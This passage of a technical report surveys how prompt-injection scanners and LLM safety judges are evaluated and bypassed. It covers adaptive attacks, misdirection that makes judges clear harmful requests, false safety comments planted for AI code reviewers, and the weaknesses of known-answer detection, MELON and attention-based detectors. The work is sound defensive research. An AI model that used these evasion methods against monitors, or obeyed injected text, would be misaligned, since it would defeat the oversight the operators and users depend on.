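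*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, used the same attack method on two newer open models. The table gives the success rates.

| Protected model | No defense | Prompt Guard 2 | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.3% | 52.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% |

Most of the attacks that got past Prompt Guard 2 did so before they were adapted. On gpt-oss-20b, the starting attacks already succeeded 49.9 percent of the time, and revising them added less than 3 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that Prompt Guard barely reduced the static attack's success. PIGuard did better in both studies, but Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier each cut the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

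Failed attempts can also expose a real attacker, a risk that none of these tests counted. LLMail-Inject had no penalty for failure, whereas a company might notice 89 suspicious emails from one sender. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a feature of the open-source scanner prompt-shield (not Microsoft's product) that makes it stricter with a source after repeated texts from that source score just below the threshold. So far the only evidence for this feature is a single software test. It also can't help against someone who practices on a private copy of the scanner and sends only the finished attack.

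### Does stacking scanners help?

Nasr and colleagues say that using several scanners and blocking a text if any of them flags it "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem" and that their attacks still worked against combined guardrails. They give no success rates for combinations, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

In LLMail-Inject, 17 percent of teams beat all the defenses together, compared with 32 percent who beat the judge alone. In the second phase, the organizers updated the defenses and added new ones, including a filter that blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. After that, no team beat the full set when it protected GPT-4o mini, but the paper's leaderboard lists three teams that beat it when it protected Phi-3, a weaker model. The organizers changed so many things at once that they can't tell which changes helped.

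These findings are compatible. A combination of defenses that one team in six can beat isn't robust by Nasr and colleagues' standard, but it's a real improvement for anyone running an email assistant. Much of the benefit probably comes from variety. The LLMail-Inject defenses worked in different ways, so the judge could still catch a text that fooled the classifier. By contrast, three of the four scanners that Nasr and colleagues tested are similar models derived from DeBERTa. Combining defenses also adds up their false alarms, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the 10 percent rate on the Enron emails is too high for real use without further tuning.

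Some of the evidence for stacking detectors is weaker than it looks. When the LLMail-Inject researchers later reran their detectors on 25,323 attacks from the first phase, the best combinations caught 99.8 percent, but the judge alone caught 99.4 percent. The rerun was also a static test, since nobody could revise the attacks to beat the combinations.

Munirathinam's test has a similar gap because its adaptive inputs targeted only one of prompt-shield's detectors. They reduced that detector's detection rate from 100 percent to zero, while the full set of detectors caught all 20. This shows that the other detectors can catch attacks that one misses, but it doesn't show how the full set would perform against an attacker who targeted all of them.

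### How far to trust an adaptive test

Nasr and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defense should try as hard as possible to break it and call it robust only if they fail. A skeptic could object that any defense will break given enough tries, so the test can't tell good defenses from bad ones.

Some defenses have held up in testing, though. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call. An attack written to beat Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for the standard attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter written in ordinary program code checked the model's answers for secrets and let none through in 15,000 attacks. Neither defense has to recognize an injection, which is hard for scanners to do.

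The result also depends on the attacker, which is a more serious difficulty. With the same number of tries against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' automated method succeeded 28.0 percent of the time and an earlier one succeeded 18.1 percent of the time. A developer who had tested PIGuard with only the earlier method would have thought it considerably safer. The attack that failed against Progent was a single handwritten template, so a stronger attacker might do better.

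A successful adaptive attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human attackers in 29 scenarios. The search found no successful attack in nearly a third of them, but people succeeded in all 29.

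## Whether injected text can manipulate the scanner itself

Most of the attacks discussed so far are forms of evasion, in which the scanner performs its usual task but scores the attack too low. In manipulation, the attacker changes the task, for example by instructing the scanner to give a particular verdict or by getting it to judge something other than the attack. Only scanners that take instructions, such as LLM judges, are open to manipulation.

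An encoder classifier learns its task during training. Meta says it trained Prompt Guard 2 on a large corpus of known vulnerabilities. If a document contains a claim that it is safe, the classifier processes the claim as a few more tokens, which may raise or lower the score. The claim could count against the document if many attacks in the training data contained similar claims.

An LLM judge receives its task as text every time it runs. If x is the text to check and q is the judge's instructions, the two kinds of scanner compute

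- encoder classifier: s(x)
- LLM judge: s(q + x)

where the plus sign means that the application joins the two texts into one sequence. The judge has to infer which parts of the sequence are its instructions and which are material to assess, and x can contain text that seems to belong to q. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness in the protected model. Some scanners even use it as a signal, by running a model as bait and checking whether the text diverts it.

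This weakness comes with an advantage, since a developer can change what a judge looks for by rewriting q but must retrain an encoder to change its task. The damage is also limited, because a judge usually has no tools and can only give a wrong verdict. But if the application relies on that verdict, the attack gets through.

Test results often don't show whether an attacker evaded a judge or manipulated it. For example, the text that Zhan and colleagues optimized against an LLM judge may have made the injection look harmless, or it may have interfered with the judge's instructions. Telling the two apart requires an experiment designed to do so.

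### The developers' own warnings

OpenAI's developer guide *How to use guardrails* says that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself". A single prompt injection could therefore manipulate both the guardrail and the model it protects. Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) dates the guide to December 2023, so the problem was publicly known well before most of the scanners described here existed. OpenAI suggests combining LLM guardrails with fixed rules or more traditional machine-learning models, which take no instructions.

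One example in the guide's sample code puts the judge's criteria, the scoring steps and the untrusted text to assess in a single message. Another puts the instructions in a system message, which models are trained to prioritize over user messages, and the text to assess in a separate user message. The second arrangement gives the model more information about which instructions to follow, but the model still has to learn to treat the two messages differently.

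In *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta's researchers introduced a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They also warned that prompt injection might "alter or bypass its intended use". Llama Guard normally outputs only a short classification, but it can continue any text it receives because it is still a language model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, classify content according to a policy that the developer writes. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a prompt-hijacking test. The system message tells the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say the phrase anyway.

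The smaller model scored 0.512 and the larger one 0.728, where higher is better. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them scored 0.639 and 0.780. On the same test, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.917, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training the models to judge content therefore seems to have made them easier to hijack. However, the larger safeguard model was better than its predecessor at keeping its system message secret, scoring 0.993 compared with 0.832. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why the safeguard models tend to do worse on this group of tests.

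The score of 0.512 shows that the separation between the two messages is unreliable in a model that depends on it. The score doesn't measure how often an attacker can change the model's verdicts, because OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, which the safeguard models aren't intended for, and the attacker's goal was to get a forbidden phrase rather than a false classification.

### Persuading a judge or confusing it

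*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) investigated what makes five judges give the wrong verdict. The judges were Mistral's Shieldstral, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which all screen for harmful content rather than prompt injection.

Kanwat took harmful requests that each judge had flagged, added text aimed at that judge, and counted how many it then cleared. The requests stayed unchanged, so rewording can't explain the results. Some of the added text was a bare instruction meant to persuade the judge. Other text was meant to misdirect the judge by confusing it about what it was judging. A misdirected judge may give a correct verdict on harmless text supplied by the attacker instead of assessing the harmful request.

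The table's second column gives the share of harmful requests each judge caught without an attack. The other columns give bypass rates among the requests it caught.

| Judge | Caught without attack | Instruction only | Misdirection, chosen in advance | Misdirection, strongest | Misdirection toward harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 50% | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62% | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
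| ShieldGemma | 28% | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 57% | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% | 9.4% |

Bare instructions got at most 7.0 percent of requests past four judges and 20.2 percent past ShieldGemma, while the strongest misdirection got at least 93 percent past every judge. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Kanwat picked the strongest of 52 kinds of attack for each judge after seeing the results, but tried only a few simple instructions. The column for misdirection chosen in advance is a fairer guide. Kanwat revised that attack for Qwen3Guard on separate data and settled on it before the final tests, where it got between 71.7 and 100 percent of requests past the judges.

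A better-worded instruction might also work more often. In a smaller test on 30 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard labeled 20 percent safe when the injected text ordered it to return the safe verdict, and none when the text only claimed that the content was safe.

The last column tests whether misdirection works by changing what the judge assesses, in which case the verdict should depend on the text the attacker supplies. On four of the judges it did, with a bypass rate of at most 13.6 percent when that text was itself harmful. Kanwat also tested 40 different texts on Shieldstral. Texts that the judge rated clearly harmless on their own got 98 percent of the requests past it, and those it rated clearly harmful got none through. An attack that simply made the judge approve everything wouldn't produce this pattern.

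ShieldGemma was the exception. The same attack cleared about 84 percent of requests whether the supplied text was harmful or harmless, so the added text seems to have disturbed the judge's score regardless of its meaning, which is closer to evasion than to manipulation. On Llama Guard 3, harmless extra text cleared 41.2 percent of flagged requests even without misdirection, compared with 4.3 percent on Shieldstral. Kanwat looked for the cause inside Shieldstral's network but couldn't find it, so the explanation is based on how the judges behaved.

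These results cast doubt on some obvious precautions. Telling the judge to ignore any instructions in the text it is assessing made no difference on Shieldstral, because text can misdirect the judge without containing an instruction. Marking off or cleaning up the untrusted text still left bypass rates of 88 to 93 percent. Keeping the judge's exact question secret didn't protect Shieldstral either. Putting the policy in a system message, as gpt-oss-safeguard's format does, didn't help enough. Retraining the judge helped more, but an attacker who could see its score still got through.

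Misdirection also needs less feedback from the scanner than evasion often does. Nasr and colleagues' automated search relied on the scanner's score. Kanwat's attacker saw no scores in the main tests, yet in a test on Shieldstral, the same added text got all 75 requests past the scanner. Limiting what the scanner reveals may therefore do little to stop misdirection.

Kanwat didn't test injection scanners, or attacks placed in retrieved documents or tool results. Similar attacks would probably work on injection scanners, though, because Kanwat's explanation doesn't depend on whether the judge is looking for harmful requests or injected instructions. The study also measured only whether attacks got past the judge. In a real application, the protected model would receive the attacker's additions along with the original request, and it might comply, refuse, or respond to the harmless part instead.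 The bypass rates are therefore upper limits on how often these attacks would have done harm.

### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Security vendors have reported similar weaknesses in products and widely used models. In October 2025, HiddenLayer claimed it had defeated both the jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit by manipulating the language model behind them, according to Malwarebytes. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research lab, Unit 42, claimed it could make LLM judges approve policy violations 99 percent of the time and that retraining could bring that rate close to zero, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing defenses fail.

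Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) provides evidence that people try this outside of research. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and checks them for abuse with the help of language models. In March 2026, its threat researchers were investigating customers who used the platform to route VPN and proxy traffic when they found scripts containing notices to AI reviewers that falsely described the code as safe.

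The researchers then ran a controlled test. They took 100 scripts they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive, added false safety notices in different amounts and languages, and asked seven models to classify the scripts. Cloudflare doesn't name the models but divides them into cheaper, faster ones and flagship ones. The test took 18,400 model calls.

The notices lowered detection on some models and raised it on others. One of the cheaper models flagged 90 percent of the original scripts but only 67 percent after the researchers added a modest number of notices. Another cheap model flagged 91 percent of the scripts that had the most notices, because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. One flagship model's detection rate hardly changed with small numbers of notices but rose from 67 to 76 percent with large numbers. An earlier, smaller study by the same team, using short pieces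 of code, had suggested that notices were mostly counterproductive.

Cloudflare concludes that notices reduce detection most when they make up a very small share of the script. The average detection rate was then 53.3 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the original scripts. Script length may partly explain this, because a fixed number of notices makes up a smaller share of a longer script, and the models did badly on long scripts with or without notices. They caught nearly all of the small scripts but only 12 to 18 percent of the largest. In at least one size group, a moderate number of notices improved detection by 4.9 percentage points. Cloudflare considers length a bigger problem than deceptive language, so evasion through length worked better than manipulation in this test.

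With extreme numbers of notices, two of the flagship models also sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared detection rates by share of notices, so those rates don't count such failures. If an application treats a missing verdict as approval, an attacker can succeed without getting the model to return a wrong verdict.

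The test also can't measure false alarms, because all 100 scripts were malicious. Notices in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points, apparently because the model treated the language as a sign of social engineering. The results count this as an improvement, even though the same model might also flag harmless scripts with comments in Russian.

Manipulation is easier in this setting than in prompt injection. The notices sit in comments, which have no effect when the script runs, so the attacker can write anything there without weakening the attack. An injected instruction has to work on the protected model, and text aimed at the judge may interfere with it. Comments are also easier to defend against. Cloudflare recommends deleting them before the model scans the script, but an email or web page has no equivalent part that a developer can always remove without losing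 meaning.

### A test that found no reliable manipulation

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The GuardrailAgent system detects jailbreaks and is built mainly on GPT-4.1-mini. Its input check flags prompts that closely match any of about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, then compares the rest with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak techniques. Another check examines the protected model's answer.

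Chang and colleagues added five standard prompt-injection patterns to jailbreak prompts to try to make the input check answer "uncertain" instead of flagging them. The check caught 93.1 percent of the original prompts and between 85.9 and 93.1 percent of the modified ones, depending on the pattern. They report that none of the patterns could reliably force an "uncertain" answer. They attribute most of the decline to the added text making the prompts less similar to known jailbreaks, which would be accidental evasion rather than manipulation.

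Even if that explanation is right, the decline matters to a defender, because the application receives the same wrong verdict whether the attacker misled the model or made the prompt harder to match. With the most effective pattern, the share of jailbreaks that passed the input check roughly doubled, from 6.9 to 14.1 percent.

Chang and colleagues call the test adaptive, but it used fixed patterns from earlier research and didn't revise them in response to the system's answers, so it is closer to what this report calls a static test. The system's design may also have made manipulation hard to observe. A known jailbreak with a few extra lines still resembles the original, so the comparison with known prompts could flag it without relying on a judgment that the added text might influence. The researchers also put markers around the user's text before passing it to the model. Kanwat found that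 similar markers gave Shieldstral little protection, so the markers may have contributed less than the comparison did.

The researchers did run one test that adapted to the system, in which a language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, over up to 20 rounds, to stop each prompt from matching known jailbreaks. This got 232 prompts past the comparison with known jailbreaks, but only 48 past the whole input check. Only 20 of those then worked on the protected model, a success rate of 1.4 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the original prompts. As in Biswas's rewording experiment, optimizing only to avoid detection left the attacker worse off. But this attack only tried to evade a single component. In both tests, the researchers didn't search for text that would make the model at the center of GuardrailAgent misjudge its input. The study is therefore evidence that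 stock injections don't easily manipulate this system, but it doesn't contradict Kanwat's findings.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might target the defense itself, but their tests don't cover attacks through the data GuardrailAgent learns from. It automatically updates its collection of jailbreaks from public datasets, which it selects partly by likes and downloads, so text published elsewhere can influence later verdicts. Harmless prompts have already entered the collection by accident. GuardrailAgent flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled an ordinary travel-planning prompt that a public dataset had listed as a jailbreak. Anyone who could add more prompts like that to a popular dataset might be able to make the scanner block legitimate requests.

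## Scanners that watch how a model reacts to the text

A language model that follows instructions in the text it inspects can't reliably judge whether that text is an attack, but its reaction is useful evidence. Some scanners use such a model as a sensor. They give it a simple task, add the suspect text, and flag the text if the sensor's behavior changes. These scanners don't need to recognize attack phrases, so a polite instruction should be as easy to detect as a blatant one if the sensor follows both equally readily.

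### Known-answer detection

The simplest version is known-answer detection, which Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, credit to a 2022 Twitter post by the developer Yohei Nakajima. To check the web page about baking bread, the scanner would do the following:

1. Generate a random secret, such as a string of seven letters.
2. Write an instruction telling the sensor to repeat the secret and ignore the text that follows.
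3. Add the web page and run the sensor on the whole prompt.
4. Look for the secret in the output, and flag the page if the secret is missing.

If the page only describes baking, the sensor has one instruction to follow and should repeat the secret. If the page also tells any AI to write a poem, the sensor may write the poem instead. An attacker can't get around this by putting the secret in the page, because they would have to guess it from about 8 billion seven-letter strings.

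*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method the most effective of the detectors it compared, but the method missed injections that failed to override the instruction about the secret. An off-the-shelf model is also an inconsistent detector. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one wrongly flagged up to 10 percent of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21 percent of injections that an algorithm had optimized.

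### Training the sensor to follow injections

Most training against prompt injection teaches a model to ignore injected instructions. Liu and colleagues did the opposite with DataSentinel's sensor, because the more readily it follows injections, the more of them it exposes. They also generated attacks against the sensor during training, which makes this a form of adversarial training. The objective is

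min_g [ (1/N) Σ max_x A(x) + (β/M) Σ ℓ(k, g(d + c)) ]

where

A(x) = −ℓ(k, g(d + x)) − α · ℓ(y, f(u + x))

The plus signs inside g and f join two texts, and the other symbols mean:

- g is the sensor and f is the protected model
- k is the secret and d is the instruction to repeat it
- c is a clean text and x is a text containing an injection
- u is the application's own instruction, such as "summarize this page", and y is the output the attacker wants
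- ℓ is the loss, which is small when a model is likely to produce the stated output and large when it isn't
- M is the number of ordinary tasks in the training data, N is the number of pairs of an ordinary task and an injected one, and the two sums run over these
- α and β are weights, which Liu and colleagues set to 1

The inner problem, max_x, simulates the attacker by searching for a text that makes A as large as possible, which requires both losses in A to be small. When they are, the sensor repeats the secret, so the text passes, and the protected model produces the output the attacker wants. Without the second loss, the search could return texts that pass the sensor but don't produce that output.

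The outer problem, min_g, represents the defender, who adjusts the sensor's weights. The adjustment raises the loss on the attacker's texts, so that the sensor stops repeating the secret when there is an injection. The last term limits false alarms by keeping the loss low on clean texts, so that the sensor still repeats the secret for them.

Nobody can solve such a problem exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternated between the two sides for three rounds. They also simplified the attacker's search by optimizing one string for use in all the texts, which they acknowledge may have weakened the simulated attacks. Training took about three hours on one graphics card.

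Against nine existing attacks, DataSentinel's false-negative rate was at most 7 percent and usually rounded to zero. Its false-positive rate was at most 1 percent, but the clean texts came from standard language datasets, including one of text messages, and may have contained few instructions. Liu and colleagues warn that DataSentinel can also flag harmless instructions, so it may raise more false alarms on ordinary work email, which often contains requests.

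### Attacks that leave the secret in the output

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to DataSentinel, giving the attacker the weights of both models but not the secret. The injected task was always to classify sentiment as positive or negative. DataSentinel missed at most 6 percent of these attacks when the application had a different task, but 87 percent when it was also classifying sentiment. When the tasks match, the attacker only needs to add text that leads the model to the wrong answer, and nothing in that text conflicts with the instruction to repeat the secret.

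Nasr and colleagues then showed that DataSentinel can also fail when the two tasks differ. They used sentiment classification as the application's task and spam detection as the attacker's, then swapped them. Their automated attack got past DataSentinel in every case, and the protected model performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy (the share of correct answers, not the attack success rate), about as well as with no defense. They attribute the failure to text that redefined the task's terms without openly replacing the task.

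Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that known-answer detection has a flaw that training can't fix. The method assumes that the secret will appear only if the sensor follows the scanner's instruction. The attacker doesn't know the secret, but the sensor receives it in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The sensor can therefore follow the attacker's instruction and still output the secret. This gives the false-negative rate two parts:

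FNR = ε₁ + ε₂

ε₁ is the probability that the sensor follows the scanner's instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected instruction and outputs the secret anyway. With an ordinary injection, such as a request to write a poem, ε₂ is practically zero because following the request won't produce the secret. An adaptive attacker can raise ε₂ to the probability that the sensor follows injected instructions at all, which DataSentinel's training increases.

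As an invented example, suppose an untrained sensor that reads a text containing an injection follows the scanner's instruction 20 percent of the time, the injected instruction 50 percent, and neither 30 percent. After training, those rates become 2, 95 and 3 percent. The sensor now misses 2 percent of ordinary injections instead of 20, but its miss rate against the adapted attack rises from 70 to 97 percent. In Choudhary and colleagues' actual tests, DataSentinel detected as few as 1.5 percent of adapted injections and did far worse against them than the model it was trained from.

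Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks based on a similar idea, and DataSentinel caught nearly all attempts. Its success against those two wordings turned out to be poor evidence of how it would handle others.

### Running the agent twice

Agents give a scanner more behavior to observe because they call tools. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, compare what an agent does with and without the user's request. Normally, the request largely determines the agent's next action. Once an injection takes over, the action depends mainly on the text that the tools returned:

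P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

MELON tests for this by running the model a second time at each step. In this masked run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, but keeps the tool results the same. MELON then compares the tool calls from the two runs and raises an alarm if any two are similar enough. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one email tells the agent to forward a bank statement to a stranger. If the agent tries to forward the statement in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason.

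The agent may finish the user's task before turning to the injected one, whereas the masked run has no user task and can start on the injection immediately. MELON therefore keeps a list of all the tool calls from the masked run and compares each call in the original run with the whole list. It ignores the accompanying text because that often differs between the runs even when the tool calls are the same, so it can't detect an injection that changes only the agent's answer, such as the line asking for a poem.

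MELON is designed to detect successful injections and let failed ones pass. Zhu and colleagues decided against a simpler scanner that raises an alarm whenever the masked run calls a tool, because many injections that work in the masked run fail when the agent has a real request to carry out. Stopping the agent for those would interrupt legitimate work.

The comparison is harder to interpret when a user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. The correct action then depends on the document, as a hijacked agent's action does. MELON will probably raise a false alarm if the masked run also carries out the document's instructions. If the neutral prompt stops the masked run from doing so, MELON may miss an injection in the same document.

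Zhu and colleagues reported that MELON, combined with a defense that changes the wording of the prompt, reduced the attack success rate to 0.32 percent on GPT-4o. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, another model from the original evaluation. Their automated search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about the defense, and 95 percent of the time with information about how MELON works. The two studies used different setups, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to adaptive attacks.

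The 76 percent figure matters more for MELON's design, because keeping the neutral prompt secret would have protected the agent in at most a quarter of cases. By trial and error, the search had found injections that made the agent call the attacker's tools only when it had a real user request. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON could write injections to do this deliberately.

### When the protected model reacts but the sensor doesn't

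These scanners rely on an injection visibly changing the sensor's behavior whenever it changes the protected model's. Using the same model for both jobs might seem to guarantee this, since text that doesn't divert the model during the check shouldn't divert it afterward.

Liu and colleagues tested that argument with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injection, one with StruQ and the other with SecAlign. Each served as both sensor and protected model in known-answer detection. The application's task was to detect hate speech, and the attacker optimized text to get past the check. The sensor missed 99 percent of the attacks with the StruQ model and 95 percent with the SecAlign model. Of the missed attacks, 5 percent and 4 percent, respectively, took over the task. Accuracy at detecting hate speech also fell by 20 percentage points on both models, so even an injection that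 doesn't achieve its goal can make the application less accurate.

The same model did both jobs, but it was told to repeat a secret in one and classify a post in the other. Whether a model follows an injection depends on what else is in the prompt. MELON's masked run is closer to real use because it includes the actual tool results, but it still replaces the user's request.

### Reading the reaction inside the model

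A scanner can monitor the protected model's internal activity while the model processes the real prompt, so no artificial task is needed. Attention Tracker monitors attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier part of a text when it computes the next step. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern, and in some of them attention shifts from the user's instruction to the injected one during an attack. Attention Tracker measures how much attention these heads still give the user's instruction and flags the text if that amount is too low.

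Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Tracker on two benchmarks in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenPromptInjection covers seven language tasks, and MMLU-PI uses multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the false-negative rates for a standard static attack and for text they optimized to lower Attention Tracker's score while still controlling the model.

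| Benchmark | Static attack | Adaptive, added text only | Adaptive, instruction also altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0% | 66% | 96% |
| MMLU-PI | 69% | 100% | 100% |

Attention Tracker missed 69 percent of the attacks on MMLU-PI despite an AUROC of 1.00. It gave practically every attack a higher score than every clean text, but most of the attacks still fell below its threshold. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers shouldn't judge a detector by AUROC alone.

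The adaptive results challenge the idea of a sensor more directly. The protected model and the sensor were the same small model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, so differences between models can't explain the misses. Every text that escaped detection also made the model give the attacker's answer, so a model can evidently follow an injection without the shift in attention that Attention Tracker measures. When the researchers altered the instruction too, the text no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction, which they think is why the miss rate on OpenPromptInjection rose further. The researchers had access to the model's weights. They tested only 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other, so the exact rates are uncertain, and larger models might behave differently.

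### Successful and failed attacks leave different signs

Attention Tracker is one of five detection methods that Gupta and Tembey tested, all of which read a model's internal activity. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and sorted the attacks by whether the model followed the injected instruction. About 40 percent succeeded on Qwen and 28 percent on Gemma. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating the attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

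| Method | What it looks for | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | loss of attention to the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | signs that the model has just received an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | untrusted text that the model represents like a system instruction | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
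| PIShield | signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens did better on failed attacks than on successful ones, while the other three methods did better on successful ones. J-Lens did little better than chance on the attacks that succeeded against Gemma. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens respond to the model's recognition of an attack, while Attention Tracker is closer to measuring the injection's influence on the answer.

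Two other 2026 studies that Gupta and Tembey cite also distinguish recognizing an injection from resisting it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which an agent had received an injection and their probe had detected it. In 47 percent of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but didn't act to avoid it. In *BASIS*, Qin and colleagues trained a detector that identified injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting which injections would succeed was only 0.707. A detector trained on the outcome of each attack averaged 0.953.

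A developer who can block only a few texts would prefer a detector that finds the attacks most likely to work. A developer who wants to know who is attacking the application also needs to find the failed attacks. For both, a high overall detection score is not evidence that the detector catches successful attacks.

The difference between the two groups of methods may partly reflect how Gupta and Tembey built their test set. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks started as failed attacks that they strengthened using a single recipe, so those attacks share some wording. But the same pattern appeared on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks came from that recipe, which makes this explanation less likely. The researchers also adapted some methods to fit a common prompt format, so the scores aren't a fair ranking of the original designs.

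Attention Tracker's score of 0.949 on Qwen is compatible with its failure in Jia and colleagues' tests because the attacks differed. Gupta and Tembey strengthened attacks only to make the model comply and gave the attacker no information about the detectors' scores. Under those conditions, successful injections usually drew attention away from the user's instruction. Jia and colleagues specifically searched for, and found, injections that succeeded without drawing attention away.

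Methods that read internal activity also need access to the protected model's weights, which developers who use a commercial model through an API don't have. These developers can run a separate open model and read its activity instead, but then they again have to assume that both models react to an injection the same way.

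## How the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks

Someone usually has to set the threshold score at which a scanner raises an alarm, whether the scanner reads a text or measures how a model reacts to it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

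The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is higher than any score and the scanner flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises when the newly flagged texts are attacks and moves right when they are harmless. It ends in the top right corner, where the scanner flags everything. A perfect scanner's curve goes straight up before it moves right. Random scores produce a diagonal line, on which the scanner flags the same share of attacks as of harmless texts.

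Developers can move along a scanner's curve by changing the threshold, but they need a different scanner to get a better curve. In the eBay test, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10 percent of harmless texts but only 7 percent of attacks, so at that threshold it did slightly worse than flagging texts at random. Some hosted services limit which points on the curve developers can choose. Prompt Shields offers only one because it returns just true or false, while Model Armor offers three through its sensitivity levels.

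### Why AUROC can mislead

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, weights all false-positive rates equally, including rates of 50 or 80 percent, which are too high for any application. A scanner can therefore have a high AUROC and still be useless at false-positive rates low enough for practical use.

Suppose a hypothetical Scanner A gives 4 percent of harmless texts, perhaps those that discuss computer security, higher scores than any attack, and gives the rest lower scores than any attack. A random attack then scores higher than a random harmless text 96 percent of the time, so Scanner A's AUROC is 0.96. A hypothetical Scanner B gives 70 percent of attacks higher scores than any harmless text but can't distinguish the other 30 percent from harmless texts. Attacks in the first group always score higher than a random harmless text, and those in the second do so half the time, so Scanner B's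 AUROC is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85.

| Scanner | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 4% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.85 | 70.3% | 71.2% | 73.0% |

To keep scanner A's false-positive rate at 1 percent, the developer has to set the threshold among the security texts' scores, above the score of every attack, so the scanner catches no attacks. Scanner A is better if the application can tolerate a false-positive rate of 4 percent. Otherwise, scanner B is better.

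Real classifiers show a milder version of the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published in May 2026, reports both AUROC and true-positive rates under strict limits on false alarms. The researchers trained several classifiers on 694 prompts and tested them on data from other sources. One test paired 339 injections with NotInject, the 339 harmless texts full of attack vocabulary that Li and colleagues published with PIGuard. Another used a benchmark from the company Qualifire, with 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts. The table gives averages over three versions of the training data. RoBERTa is an encoder like DeBERTa, and the last row adds handwritten rules for detecting signs such as fake system messages.

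| Classifier | NotInject: AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | Qualifire: AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.92 | 23% | 54% | 0.74 | 4% | 15% |
| DeBERTa | 0.88 | 35% | 60% | 0.82 | 10% | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 11% | 35% | 0.84 | 10% | 31% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.76 | 28% | 44% | 0.81 | 12% | 31% |

On the NotInject test, the word-frequency classifier had the highest AUROC, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Adding the rules to RoBERTa lowered its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.76 but more than doubled the share of attacks it caught at that false-positive rate.

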